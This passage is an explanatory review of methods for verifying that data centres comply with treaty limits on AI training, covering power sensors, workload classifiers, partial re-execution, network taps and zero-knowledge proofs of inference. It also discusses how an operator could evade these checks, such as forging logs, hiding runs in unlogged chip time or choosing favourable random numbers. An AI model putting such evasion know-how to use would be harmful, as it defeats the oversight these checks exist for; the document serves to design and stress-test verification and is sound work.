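
For changes that do alter the current, Scher and Thiergart propose giving inspectors temporary access to the operator's code. The operator runs its common, permitted workloads while the inspectors read the code to confirm what is running and take reference measurements. The sensors then work without access to the code, and the inspectors return when the readings depart from the reference or the operator introduces a new type of workload.

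The reference in effect has versions, each valid for a particular combination of model, software, number format and chip. Old versions need to be withdrawn when the operator stops using the combinations they cover, because every recording widens the range of behaviour that the monitor accepts, and the gap between permitted work and disguised training is already small.

Between a new model's launch and the completion of its recordings, someone also has to confirm by other means what the chips are running. The inspectors could stay and keep reading the code, or the verifier could recompute samples of the declared work. Alternatively, the operator could delay the launch until the recordings are complete.

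The main drawback is the risk to secrecy, because inspectors have to see the code when it is new, which is when rivals would most like to have it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site with limited contact with their home country. They say the secrets could be obsolete within months or a couple of years if AI progress is fast. However, a developer that changed its architecture every few months would keep exposing new secrets, so the restrictions on its inspectors might never end.

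The operator could keep its users' data private by having inspectors watch a model process harmless text, since it should draw much the same current whether it answers questions about sport or cybersecurity. But inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they are reading is the code that is running, and if they are wrong they could record training as permitted work. It is also unclear how finely to divide workloads. If the same model needs one recording for 16 chips and another for 128, inspectors will have to visit often.

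### Classifiers built elsewhere

Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could record the power patterns of the permitted workloads on similar hardware of its own. The verifier would then not need to measure on the operator's chips, but it would still need the operator's workload and would have to buy each new type of chip. Being able to predict the power pattern from a description of the workload and the cluster would help, but they list this as an open problem.

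A classifier fitted to examples of training and inference from other data centres would not need the operator's code. Scher and Thiergart doubted that such a classifier would cope with unfamiliar architectures, software and chips. Results for unfamiliar chips have since been better than they feared. Rahman and Tajdari ran undisguised workloads on nine models of Nvidia chip from four generations, taking readings from the chips' own counters rather than an outside sensor. They tested each model with a classifier fitted to the other eight, and accuracy was always above 99 percent. When they fitted the classifier to data from a single consumer graphics card, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50 percent. Having varied examples evidently matters a lot, and nobody knows whether examples from Nvidia chips would be enough for another company's design.

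Gargiulo and Kulp used an external probe to record the current of one H200 as it ran 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier was 97 percent accurate on models it had not been trained on. All 17 models were transformers, two of them mixtures of experts, so the result is good evidence about new transformers but little evidence about a new architecture.

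Kimpson then fitted two classifiers to Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, following their method, and applied them to his own recordings from the same type of chip. One classifier labelled all the declared prefill as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4 percent of it, but missed every window of one kind of disguised training. Differences in equipment may explain part of this, since Kimpson could not fully reproduce the original accuracy even on the original recordings. But a verifier would face such differences too, and nothing about either classifier showed in advance which mistake it would make. The verifier would have to test each classifier on known workloads at the operator's site, which would again require sending inspectors.

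## Checking a computation by repeating parts of it

In partial re-execution, the operator keeps a detailed record of its work and the verifier repeats randomly chosen parts of it. If the results match the record, the record is probably accurate. Scher and Thiergart expected this method to survive a change of paradigm with only its details altered. This is reasonable because a computer can repeat a computation without anyone classifying it first. But the method needs a complete record, which some newer training methods make harder to keep.

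For a training run, the procedure has five steps:

1. During training, the operator regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights. It also logs the data, code and settings between checkpoints, and the random seeds, the numbers from which software generates repeatable "random" choices.
2. The operator sends the verifier a commitment to the log. This short cryptographic value reveals nothing about the log, but the operator can no longer alter the log without the verifier finding out.
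3. The verifier picks segments at random, each running from one checkpoint to the next.
4. The operator brings the records of those segments to a secure facility that both sides guard.
5. Computers in the facility start from the first checkpoint, repeat the training steps, and compare the result with the second checkpoint.

For inference, a segment can be a single prompt and its answer. In both cases the operator has to commit to the log before it learns which segments the verifier will pick.

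Baker and colleagues trace the idea to two papers. Jia and colleagues introduced it in 2021 as "proof-of-learning", a way for someone to show that they had trained a model. In 2023, Shavit adapted it to rules on large training runs and proposed that the chips log some of the values for inspectors to compare.

### How many segments to repeat

Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier repeats k of them. Each check misses the false segments with probability 1 − f, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^k. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* gives these examples. If 1 percent of segments are false, 300 checks find at least one with 95.1 percent probability. If 0.1 percent are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for the same confidence.

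The total number of segments does not appear in the formula, so if a given percentage of records is false, finding a false one takes no more checks in a large data centre than in a small one. But the treaty in the earlier example bans a fixed amount of training, not a percentage. One forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would take up about 8 percent of a year's work for a thousand H100s. If the operator recorded it as something else, 35 checks would probably expose it. The same run is only 0.08 percent of a year's work for 100,000 H100s, and the verifier would need about 3,600 checks for the same chance of exposing it.

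Better training methods have the same effect as a larger data centre. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in computing needs. At that rate, a forbidden model takes up a third as many segments each year, so the number of checks has to triple to keep the same chance of finding it. A treaty that fixed the number at 300 would fail without anyone noticing, because the 300 checks would still pass.

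### What else a matching record has to show

The formula also assumes that repeating a false segment always exposes it. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier needs assurance both that the declared computation gives the recorded result, which re-execution tests directly, and that nobody could feasibly have produced the record without doing the declared work. For the second, they list additional tests, many of which depend on how present-day models learn.

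One test requires the operator to start from random weights and use its training data in a random order that the verifier can check. This removes much of the operator's freedom to construct a false record. Other tests check for patterns that are common in training. Models tend to remember the data they saw most recently, and their performance usually improves along a smooth curve. Baker and colleagues warn that such patterns are imprecise and may hold only for a limited range of methods.

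They also suggest checking that the training code has the form of gradient descent, the family of methods behind nearly all current models. In simplified form:

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ), where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss for weights Wᵢ on data Xᵢ.

Here u is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping it short, for example under 10,000 characters of Python code, so that little can be hidden in it. The formula covers the common optimisers, including those that developers use for reinforcement learning, but not methods that find weights without gradients. Read strictly, it also excludes runs that calculate a gradient on an older copy of the weights.

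A verifier could still repeat a segment of such a run, but the code check would reject it. The two states would notice this failure and could agree on a new formula. They would then have to find out what honest training looks like with the new method, and the only people with evidence may be those who want the method approved. Re-execution therefore stays useful for longer than the tests that make a match convincing.

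### Why honest results can differ

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips split each large sum among many small processors, and the order in which they combine the results can vary with the chip, the software and the number of requests in a batch.

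Text generation magnifies these differences. A tiny change can make the model choose a different token, and everything after that token may then differ. The verifier can avoid this problem by feeding the recorded answer back into the model and checking that the model would probably have chosen each token. This is also faster than generating the answer again, since the model can process all the recorded tokens at once.

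Developers can instead remove the variation with deterministic software, which always adds numbers in the same order. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines published such software for inference. In the company's test, it took 42 seconds to answer a set of requests that standard software answered in 26. By 2026, the company was reporting a performance loss of about 5 percent for deterministic training runs, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek described its loss as minimal. The figures for inference and training are not directly comparable, and a company with more heavily tuned software might lose more. Still, the performance loss no longer looks like a serious obstacle.

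Cankaya proposes leaving the operator's software mostly unchanged and recording enough for the verifier to reproduce the order of addition. The operator would log the chip model, the exact weights, the way the model was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment during inference. Cankaya has built a program that uses this information to imitate a chip's rounding for one small model, Qwen3 4B. The program is slow, but that is acceptable if the verifier repeats only a small sample. The verifier must know how each new chip adds and rounds, or the facility must obtain examples of the chip.

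When a computation can't be repeated exactly, the verifier has to allow some difference between the original and repeated results. In some training experiments that Baker and colleagues cite, the hardware's random variation appeared small compared with the signs of a false record. Repeating the work on a different kind of chip adds another source of variation, which the verifier would have to remove or measure. A new number format or architecture could increase both kinds of variation. If honest results then began to fail the check, officials might widen the allowance without measuring how many false records it let through.

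Cankaya notes that a mismatch alone is not enough to identify its cause, which could be cheating, a software fault or a stray cosmic ray. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it readily accepts malfunction as an excuse, a cheater has less to fear. The two states therefore need to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches, and they would probably have to test the procedure again for each new generation of hardware.

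### Reinforcement learning out of step

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, all the machines generate attempts and then wait while the training software updates the weights. This wastes time, because some attempts take much longer than others. Many developers therefore have some machines keep generating attempts, with weights that may be several updates old, while others update the weights whenever enough attempts have arrived.

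The starting weights, settings and seeds no longer determine the result of a segment, because it also depends on which machines finished first. To make the segment repeatable, the operator has to log which version of the weights produced each attempt and which update used that attempt. If new weights arrived during an attempt, the operator also has to log the token at which they arrived. This adds very little data, but a log format designed for pre-training would have no place for it, so an honest operator's runs would fail the check until the two states agreed on a new format.

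The verifier may also need weights that the operator never saved. If the operator saves a checkpoint every 100 updates and an attempt came from the weights after update 250, the verifier has to repeat 50 updates before it can check that attempt. With more frequent checkpoints, the verifier would have fewer updates to repeat, but the operator would need more storage.

Reinforcement learning also weakens one of the additional tests, because the operator cannot put all the data into a random order beforehand if the model creates the data during training. Baker and colleagues suggest checking instead that the operator did not generate the data in a way that would help it fake a record. It is unclear how well this would work. If the verifier dropped the test, every honest segment would still match, but a match would be weaker evidence.

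The attempts may also come from another data centre. A verifier that checks only the updates would then treat the attempts as ordinary data, even though generating them may have taken most of the computing. Both sites have to keep logs that match each other.

Re-execution still handles reinforcement learning better than a bandwidth cap or a power sensor does, because the secure facility has the text itself. Reinforcement learning produces thousands of scored attempts at the same task, which look unlike most customers' requests. Detecting this pattern requires software written to look for it and a random sample that includes enough of the attempts.

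### Live tools and mixtures of experts

Models increasingly use tools, both during and after training. A model may search the web, run a program or operate software on another computer. The same search may give a different result a month later, so the verifier cannot rely on repeating it. Instead, the operator has to record each response so that the verifier can feed it to the model. The verifier can then check everything the model did, but has to trust the recorded responses.

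A closed test environment is easier to repeat than a live website, because the operator can save a copy of it. Programs that depend on the time of day or on the speed of other programs may still behave differently when they are rerun. With a live website, the verifier can at best confirm that certain data arrived at a certain time, because the log does not show how much computing the sender did to produce the data. As outside services do more of a model's work, re-execution covers a smaller part of the relevant computation, even though the share of segments that match stays the same.

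Mixtures of experts raise a more manageable problem. Baker and colleagues explain that some of these models route tokens partly by how busy each expert is. One user's answer can therefore depend on the other requests in the batch. The verifier can deal with this by repeating the whole batch, but to check one user's answer it must then bring other users' prompts into the facility.

Routing also magnifies rounding differences. If two experts suit a token almost equally well, a tiny difference can send the token to the other expert, and the results may diverge sharply. A verifier that allows only for the rounding differences of an ordinary transformer could therefore reject honest results from a mixture-of-experts model. Deterministic software solves this, or the operator can log each routing decision so that the verifier can send the tokens to the same experts.

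All these workloads are in use now, and none of them makes re-execution impossible. Scher and Thiergart's prediction has held up fairly well, but "changes of detail" understates the new log format, new allowances for rounding and new set of additional tests.

### Chip time missing from the log

A log can leave out part of what the chips did even if every segment in it is true. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any restriction on AI research has this weakness, because someone can do the prohibited work on computers that nobody effectively monitors. The weakness affects even rules that do not mention computing power, such as a required delay before a company uses a new model internally.

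Baker and colleagues propose comparing the declared work with the time the chips were active. In one version, the verifier calculates how many chip-hours the declared work accounts for by dividing the declared number of operations by the number a chip could perform in an hour at the best realistic efficiency. Efficiency is hard to estimate because chips can run at below 1 percent to around 90 percent of their theoretical speed, depending on the work and the software.

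The verifier's estimate of software efficiency can go out of date without anyone noticing. Suppose the verifier assumes that the best software reaches 40 percent of theoretical speed, and the operator's engineers improve it to 50 percent. Declared work that seems to fill the year now takes only 80 percent of it. In a data centre with a thousand H100s, the remaining time is enough for two forbidden runs. Baker and colleagues recommend deliberately high estimates, and suggest that a power sensor might detect the improved software because its pattern of power use would be unfamiliar.

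Re-execution and sensors together are one of six verification layers in their scheme. Each layer, if fully developed, is meant to be able to verify compliance by itself, so that a weakness in one does not defeat the whole scheme. The last column of the table gives the likely effect of a change in AI methods, judged from how each layer works.

| Layer | What the verifier relies on | Likely effect of new AI methods |
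|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the work they did | The chips must be able to identify new kinds of model and data |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips fits the declared work | The analysis needs rewriting |
| Analog sensors with re-execution | Repeated segments match, and declared work explains the chips' time | Log formats, allowances and efficiency estimates need revising |
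| Whistleblower programmes | Someone who knows of a violation reports it | Little direct effect |
| Interviews with staff | People with something to hide give inconsistent answers | Interviewers need to learn what to ask |
| National intelligence | Agencies find evidence independently | Little direct effect, unless violations need fewer chips and people |

The three technical layers are less independent against a change of architecture than against an attack, because one new architecture could require work on all of them at once. During that work, the states would have to rely on people. Baker and colleagues think states could start whistleblower and interview programmes with relatively little preparation, but are unsure how well these would work against a loyal and secretive workforce. If AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will be able to report a violation.

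### Recording first and evaluating later

A verifier can prepare for changes in AI by separating the collection of evidence from its evaluation. Cankaya, who works at MIRI, set out such a design in a 2026 working draft and invited experts to find its mistakes. The design is for rival states that don't trust each other's chips or software. Operators could add its equipment to existing data centres. Cankaya expects the equipment would have to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

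The design uses network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. Inspectors would ensure that a group of AI servers, perhaps a few hundred chips for inference, could communicate with the outside only through tapped cables. Each tap turns the passing data into hashes, short values that work as commitments, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. Because the tap does not try to recognise prompts, answers or files, it needs so little logic that its designers could build it without software, which leaves an attacker little to exploit.

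The operator must be sure that the tap does not leak secrets, so a simple glass splitter copies the tap's output to the operator, who calculates the same hashes and checks that they match the tap's output. The operator keeps the original data and can add a list of what each group of hashes is supposed to represent.

Evaluation takes place later, in an isolated facility inside the data centre:

1. The verifier chooses some of the hashes at random.
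2. The operator brings the matching data into the facility, with the information needed to repeat the computation.
3. At least three separate computer systems examine the data. The operator trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last.
4. Each system checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation and tests whether the work followed the rules.
5. The systems compare their conclusions and release a short answer only if they agree.

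If the operator cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If a repeated computation gives a different result, or if the systems disagree, an investigation follows.

Fast AI chips are too complicated for either state to be sure they are secure, so each system uses them only for the heavy calculation. A much simpler device gives the chips the inputs and compares their output with the recorded answer. The device withholds that answer from the chips, so a compromised chip would not have the answer it needed to fake.

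A hash depends on the exact data but not on what the data means, so the taps can stay as they are if developers adopt a new architecture. The states can write a new program to repeat the architecture's computations and run it in the facility. The old hashes still prove that the old records are genuine, so the verifier can recheck those records later with better software. A cheater would have to evade tests that had not been invented yet, although finding a forbidden training run a year later would not undo it.

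This works only if someone keeps the old data, because the verifier holds only hashes, from which nobody can recover it. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage adds about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of inference. But the records include users' private prompts, so they suggest that operators might delete the data after a few days. Deletion would protect privacy but prevent most later re-examination. They also suggest keeping only a random sample, which would protect some privacy and allow some re-examination. Repeating a computation also requires the old models, software and knowledge of the old chips, so someone has to keep those too.

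Cankaya's taps record traffic on the link that carries prompts and answers, because Cankaya considers text the most informative evidence. They normally do not record traffic on the much faster links inside each group of servers. If future models stopped writing out their reasoning, the taps would record less of what the models were doing, and better software could not recover the missing information. The facility could still repeat the computation, but judging its purpose would be harder. One of Cankaya's examples of a possible treaty rule would require frontier models to keep reasoning in a form that people can monitor, which would also protect the verification system from this change.

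Much of the system remains to be built. Cankaya lists open questions about how to install the taps securely, how to power the evaluation facility without leaking information, and whether operators can show that all the data leaving their servers is explained by the data that entered. Showing this gets harder when models use many live tools.

### Whether to verify only inference at first

Inference is easier to repeat than training. A finished model's weights stay the same, so the verifier can keep one commitment to them and check each answer from a short record. Each training step starts from the state left by the previous one, and that state can fill terabytes. One of Amodo's examples of a useful claim is that certain computers are doing only inference.

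*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a deal, called Plan A, to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its verification plan begins with inference-only verification and adds verified training later. Such an agreement would at first stop training but let data centres keep serving customers. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) explains that the verification tools are not ready, so a pause on training that began today would probably require states to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. The data centres could switch back on once verification worked.

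Supporters can also argue that early measures need not last long. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* discusses several, including wiping the servers' memory every few minutes and recomputing enough of the output that less than 0.01 percent of the channel could carry hidden data. The paper concludes that any one of them would probably make training infeasible "given current algorithms", and guesses that suitable new algorithms would take at least a year to develop, if they are possible at all. Since the measures might also take a year to introduce, governments could have two years to prepare something better. The guess excludes the case in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research, which is a large exception because a treaty on superintelligence would be meant for such a period.

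In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, Lui (December 2026) warns against staking most technical and political effort on that approach. Inference-only verification could support a pause, whereas verifying training is harder but would allow some training to continue within agreed limits. If researchers develop only inference-only verification, states that would accept limits on training but not a pause will have no way to check compliance. Lui does not call inference-only verification useless or ask researchers to rush into verifying training.

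Some of the people behind Plan A have proposed a first step that covers more than inference. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want companies to log all their computing by type of work. In their example, research to make models more capable falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing. A check that could confirm only inference would not show whether the remaining computing went to that research. Dean and Larsen say their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

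Inference-only verification also depends on training and inference remaining separate. If companies sold models that updated their weights while serving customers, the check would reject a lawful product, and the states would have to decide whether to allow it. If models instead improved by saving notes for later use, their weights would still match the commitment, so the check would pass even though the models were becoming more capable.

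Starting with inference is still sensible if states need something soon, but adding training later may require hardware changes as well as new software. In Cankaya's design, taps around a few hundred chips are enough for inference. To cover training, inspectors would have to put taps around a much larger group of chips, possibly a whole cluster, or tap the faster links inside the cluster. Cankaya thinks those links carry so much data that the taps would probably have to record only random samples. Engineers are still testing whether suitable taps will work at such speeds.

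## Cryptographic proofs of a model's answers

To repeat an operator's work, a verifier needs a secure facility that can handle the operator's weights. A zero-knowledge proof removes that need. It is a cryptographic proof that a particular set of weights, applied to a particular prompt, gave a particular answer, and it reveals nothing else about the weights. Producing the proof takes a great deal of extra computing, but the verifier can check it on an ordinary processor. The proof covers an exact list of operations, so a new kind of model needs a new list.

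### Turning a model into equations

The provider publishes a commitment to the weights. For each answer, it then proves that the committed weights satisfy a long list of equations, grouped by the model's operations. The equations use whole numbers because the cryptography needs exact arithmetic, in which the order of addition never changes the total. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) expresses DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts with 671 billion weights, in this form by scaling up every fractional number and storing it as a whole number.

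Most of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying tables of numbers. Proving that a matrix multiplication was done correctly takes little computation, because checking a product takes much less work than computing it. Suppose the provider multiplies the table X, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by the table W, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The result, Y, has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and computing it takes eight multiplications.

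To check Y, the verifier picks a random number z after the provider has committed to the tables. Say z is 10. Weighting the four entries of Y by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 gives

19 + 220 + 4,300 + 50,000 = 54,539.

The same total should come from X and W after each column of X and each row of W has been combined into one number:

(1 + 100 × 3)(5 + 10 × 6) + (2 + 100 × 4)(7 + 10 × 8) = 301 × 65 + 402 × 87 = 54,539.

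Apart from the scaling by powers of 10, this takes two multiplications. If the provider had changed the 22 to 23, the first total would be 54,549 and the check would fail. A false Y of this size can pass for at most three values of z, and real systems draw z from an enormous range. They also derive z from the commitments with a hash function, so the two parties don't have to exchange messages.

The saving grows with the size of the tables. Multiplying an a × n table by an n × b table takes a·n·b multiplications, whereas Wang's method uses roughly a·n + n·b equations. For a thousand tokens passing through a layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, that is roughly 30 million equations instead of 25 billion multiplications. The part that depends only on the weights can be reused for later prompts.

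A transformer regularly normalises its intermediate results, dividing each list of numbers by its root mean square. The proof's whole-number equations cannot express a division or a square root directly, so the provider supplies the answer and proves that it is right. For the list 3, 5, 6, 7, the squares add up to 119, and dividing by four gives 29 with a remainder of 3. Wang's method adds 1 to the 29 for numerical stability, and the provider states that the square root of 30, rounded down, is 5. The equations confirm that 29 × 4 + 3 = 119, that the remainder is less than 4, and that 30 lies between 5² and 6².

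The comparisons take the most computation to prove. Arithmetic in these systems wraps around at a very large number, as hours do on a clock, so "less than" has no direct meaning and the provider needs another way to show that a value lies within a range. Softmax, which turns a transformer's relevance scores into proportions that add up to one, also needs exponentials. Provers commonly handle it with a lookup table of inputs and correct outputs, and prove that every pair the model used appears in the table.

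Designers therefore tune their provers for each operation. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) describes an earlier prover, zkLLM, that used one special protocol for lookups and another for attention, the step in which a transformer mixes in information from earlier tokens. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) found that existing provers either could not handle the architectures of language models or were extremely inefficient.

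### FlashProve

The most capable published prover is FlashProve, which Anthropic introduced on November 2, 2026, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models*. Anthropic's researchers built it with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and other institutions. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token.

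The provider commits to the weights once. For each request, it recomputes the answer on separate hardware, records every intermediate step, including the rounding, and produces the proof. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026) explains how FlashProve handles Maverick's mixture-of-experts layers, each of which sends a token to one of 128 experts and to one more that all tokens share. FlashProve proves only the computation of the experts that ran. It also proves that the model chose the right expert, without revealing which one.

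*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) report the main results, all from one H100 with 24 processor cores.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, which then covers about 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second, in batches of 24 requests |
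| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Chip time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

An earlier open-source system, VerInf, had also produced a proof for Maverick. According to 孙, a proof for 1,000 tokens took 14.3 hours to produce and 17.7 hours to check, and filled 93.6 GB. VerInf ran on a much smaller machine and the two tasks differed, so the times are not directly comparable. Still, the newer system's proof is about 5,000 times smaller, which is a large advance.

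The figure of 110 tokens a second counts every token in the request, including the prompt. In the main test, each proof confirmed only one output token, the first after the prompt. Checking every reply token took no measurable extra time, and the system then checked about 39 reply tokens a second. A single user would not get 110 tokens a second, because one request by itself takes about 58 seconds, while a batch of 24 takes 223.

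Few providers would prove every answer if doing so took 72 times the chip time. As with re-execution, the verifier could request proofs for only a random sample, and proving one request in a thousand would add only about 7 percent to chip time. The baseline for the 72-fold figure covers only prefill. Decode, which generates the reply, usually takes more chip time, so the true multiple may be lower for long replies.

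FlashProve sends the reply first and the proof later. A user may therefore act on a tampered reply before the proof fails, and nobody can take back secrets that the reply has leaked.

Three of its limits affect how long it will stay useful. The first is that it handles at most 1,024 tokens, including both prompt and reply, while models that write out their reasoning often need many thousands. Succinct's *SP1 Lean* describes a different kind of prover, one not designed for a fixed model. Among specialised provers, the main rival is a system from a company called Attestable, which accepts up to 16,000 tokens and also needs whole-number matrix multiplication, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Attestable calls both restrictions temporary and its measurements alpha results.

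The second limit is the arithmetic. The researchers converted a public version of Maverick with 4-bit weights to whole numbers, but providers normally serve models in floating-point formats, which round differently. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the served model may pick one and the whole-number model the other, and an honest provider then cannot prove its own answer. The provider can avoid this by serving the whole-number model, if its customers accept the change.

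The third limit concerns how the model chooses a token. The tests proved that each checked token had the highest score, but many services choose at random among the likely tokens to make replies more varied.

孙 points out that even perfect proofs of inference could not rule out that the company was also training another model. The proofs would also be valid for attempts that a model generates for reinforcement learning.

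### What a new model would require

New chips should affect these proofs less than they affect power sensing or re-execution, because the equations describe a calculation on whole numbers and don't depend on which chip performed it. A new generation of chips would require at most a new version of the proving software, and old proofs would stay valid.

Changes to the model are harder to accommodate, and they are frequent. Barber (2026) recalls in *LLMs are complicated now* that the language models behind Meta's Llama were once a clean stack of repeated transformer modules. By June 2026, models used compressed, sparse, linear and sliding-window forms of attention, and developers had extended routing from the experts to other parts of the network. The table gives the likely effects of some changes on a specialised prover, inferred from the equations.

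| Change | New equations | New tuning | New security proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention, in which a token draws on only some earlier tokens | To show that the model selected the right tokens | Substantial | For the selection step |
| Another number format | For rounding and lookup tables | Substantial | To show that no value leaves the permitted range |
| Random choice among likely tokens | For the last step only | Slight | To cover the source of the random numbers |
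| A model that is not a transformer | For each unfamiliar operation | Almost from the beginning | For a new description of the whole model |

Random choice gives a provider a way to cheat, even though it looks like the smallest change. A provider that could pick its own random numbers might try thousands until the model gave an answer it liked, and then produce a valid proof that the model gave it. To prevent this, the protocol would have to fix the numbers in advance.

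Some architectural changes would make proving easier. Linear attention, for example, usually omits softmax. A modular prover also needs less rework when the architecture changes. Wang's system proves each component separately and merges the small proofs into one. Its components already include matrix multiplication, normalisation, softmax and the selection of the highest-scoring experts, so a new architecture built from those parts would mostly need them rearranged. *NANOZK*, by a different Wang (2026), goes further and proves each layer by itself, on the grounds that transformer inference divides into independent layer computations. That is true of a plain stack of layers, but designs that route information between layers in more complicated ways may not divide into independent computations.

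When a prover does not support a new model, the provider cannot produce a proof, so the failure is easy to notice. But if the regulator lets the provider serve the new model without proofs until the prover is ready, customers will move to that model, and the regulator will keep receiving valid proofs about an old model that fewer and fewer people use.

Developers' desire for secrecy makes this delay more likely. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, because the verifier needs to know which equations to check. A developer with a valuable new design would have to disclose it to prove anything about it, and would be most reluctant to do so when the design is new, which is also when the prover most needs updating.

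### The paper, the formal proof and the running code

A mistake in the equations could let a provider prove something false. To guard against this, FlashProve's designers wrote their security argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. The release includes a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one in C++ for everyday use. According to Pogorelec, Lean establishes that the slow verifier accepts only statements covered by the security theorem. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the fast one behaves the same way.

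The system thus exists in three versions: the paper, the Lean protocol and the code that runs. Anthropic does not promise that they match, so someone has to compare them by hand. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by Succinct, a company that builds provers, describes the same difficulty in the company's own work. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions mean what their author intended. To check that for a full cryptographic protocol, a reviewer may have to read a thousand lines of definitions.

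Every revision for a new architecture reopens this gap. A mistake in the definition of a new attention mechanism may mean that Lean correctly proves a theorem about a model nobody runs. A mistake in the fast verifier may let it accept false proofs even though the theorem is right. Neither mistake would raise an error. The software that produces the proofs is not formally verified either. This is less dangerous for the verifier, because a faulty proof should fail, than for the provider, because a bug could make a proof reveal something about the weights.

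AI has greatly reduced the human effort that the revisions take. Succinct formalised a protocol with about one to two times the human effort that went into writing the paper, compared with a common figure of ten times. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, reports that Lean files make up nearly 400 MB, or 95 percent, of FlashProve's public code, and that Anthropic's model Claude did most of the work. A new architecture may therefore get a machine-checked proof fairly quickly. People still have to read the definitions, and under a treaty they would come from two states, each of which would have to be satisfied.

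### Provers that accept any program

A general prover would avoid most of these revisions. A zero-knowledge virtual machine imitates a simple computer processor and can prove that it ran any program correctly. Succinct's machine, SP1, turns each processor instruction into a few rows of equations, with a separate set for each kind of operation, such as addition, subtraction or comparison. The designers have to get those sets right only once. A new model is then just another program, so the verifier and its security proof can stay the same.

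Proving is slower this way because the machine runs the program one instruction at a time and can't use the shortcut for multiplying tables. In the earlier example of a layer with 5,000 inputs and outputs, it would have to prove 25 billion multiplications separately, instead of the 30 million equations that a specialised prover needs. Each multiplication also needs other instructions to fetch the numbers and store the result.

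Designers can recover much of the speed with precompiles, which are hand-built sets of equations for common operations. A virtual machine with a precompile for matrix multiplication would handle most of a transformer efficiently and the rest slowly. If a new architecture introduced an unfamiliar operation, the prover would still work, though slowly, and engineers could write a precompile for it later. For a treaty, this seems better than a specialised prover that could not handle the operation at all, as long as the slow period is bearable. Each new precompile needs its own security review, so the gap between proof and code returns on a smaller scale.

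### Models that keep learning

All of these systems assume the weights stay the same for a long time. FlashProve's 39-minute commitment covers about 16 million requests. One H100 takes 223 seconds for every 24 requests, so it would need more than four and a half years to use up the commitment.

Suppose instead that a model learned from its users and updated its weights every hour. Committing to each new version would occupy the prover for 39 minutes, leaving time to prove about 135 requests, compared with 387 in an hour without updates. If the model updated every half hour, a single chip could not finish one commitment before the next update. The provider could add chips, but committing to a mixture-of-experts model takes a lot of computation relative to proving its answers, because the commitment has to cover all 400 billion weights while each proof involves only the weights that ran. If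 each update changed only a small part of the model, a prover designed for such updates might commit to just that part.

More hardware would not solve the other problem, which is that a commitment identifies the weights that produced an answer but not where those weights came from. If a regulator approved the version running at nine o'clock and a different version was answering at ten, the proofs would reveal the change. But the regulator would need a proof of the training itself to know that the new version came from the old one by a permitted update.

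### Proving a training run

Proving a whole training run with the methods used for inference is infeasible at present. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that it would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, the chips that trained a model in a month would need more than 40,000 years to prove the training run.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, writing in June 2026, called this impracticality "paradigm-bound". They meant that it belongs to the usual kind of prover, which converts everything to whole numbers and proves the entire computation, and that a different design could avoid it. Theirs combines a virtual machine with random sampling:

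1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the initial weights and a description of the architecture, which stays private.
2. During training, the chips commit to six intermediate results for each layer at every step, while network taps record commitments to the traffic between servers.
3. An auditor picks a step to challenge.
4. The developer reloads the weights for that step, repeats it on ordinary chips, and gives the intermediate results to the virtual machine.
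5. The virtual machine proves that these results match the earlier commitments, and that a random selection of the calculations behind them is correct.

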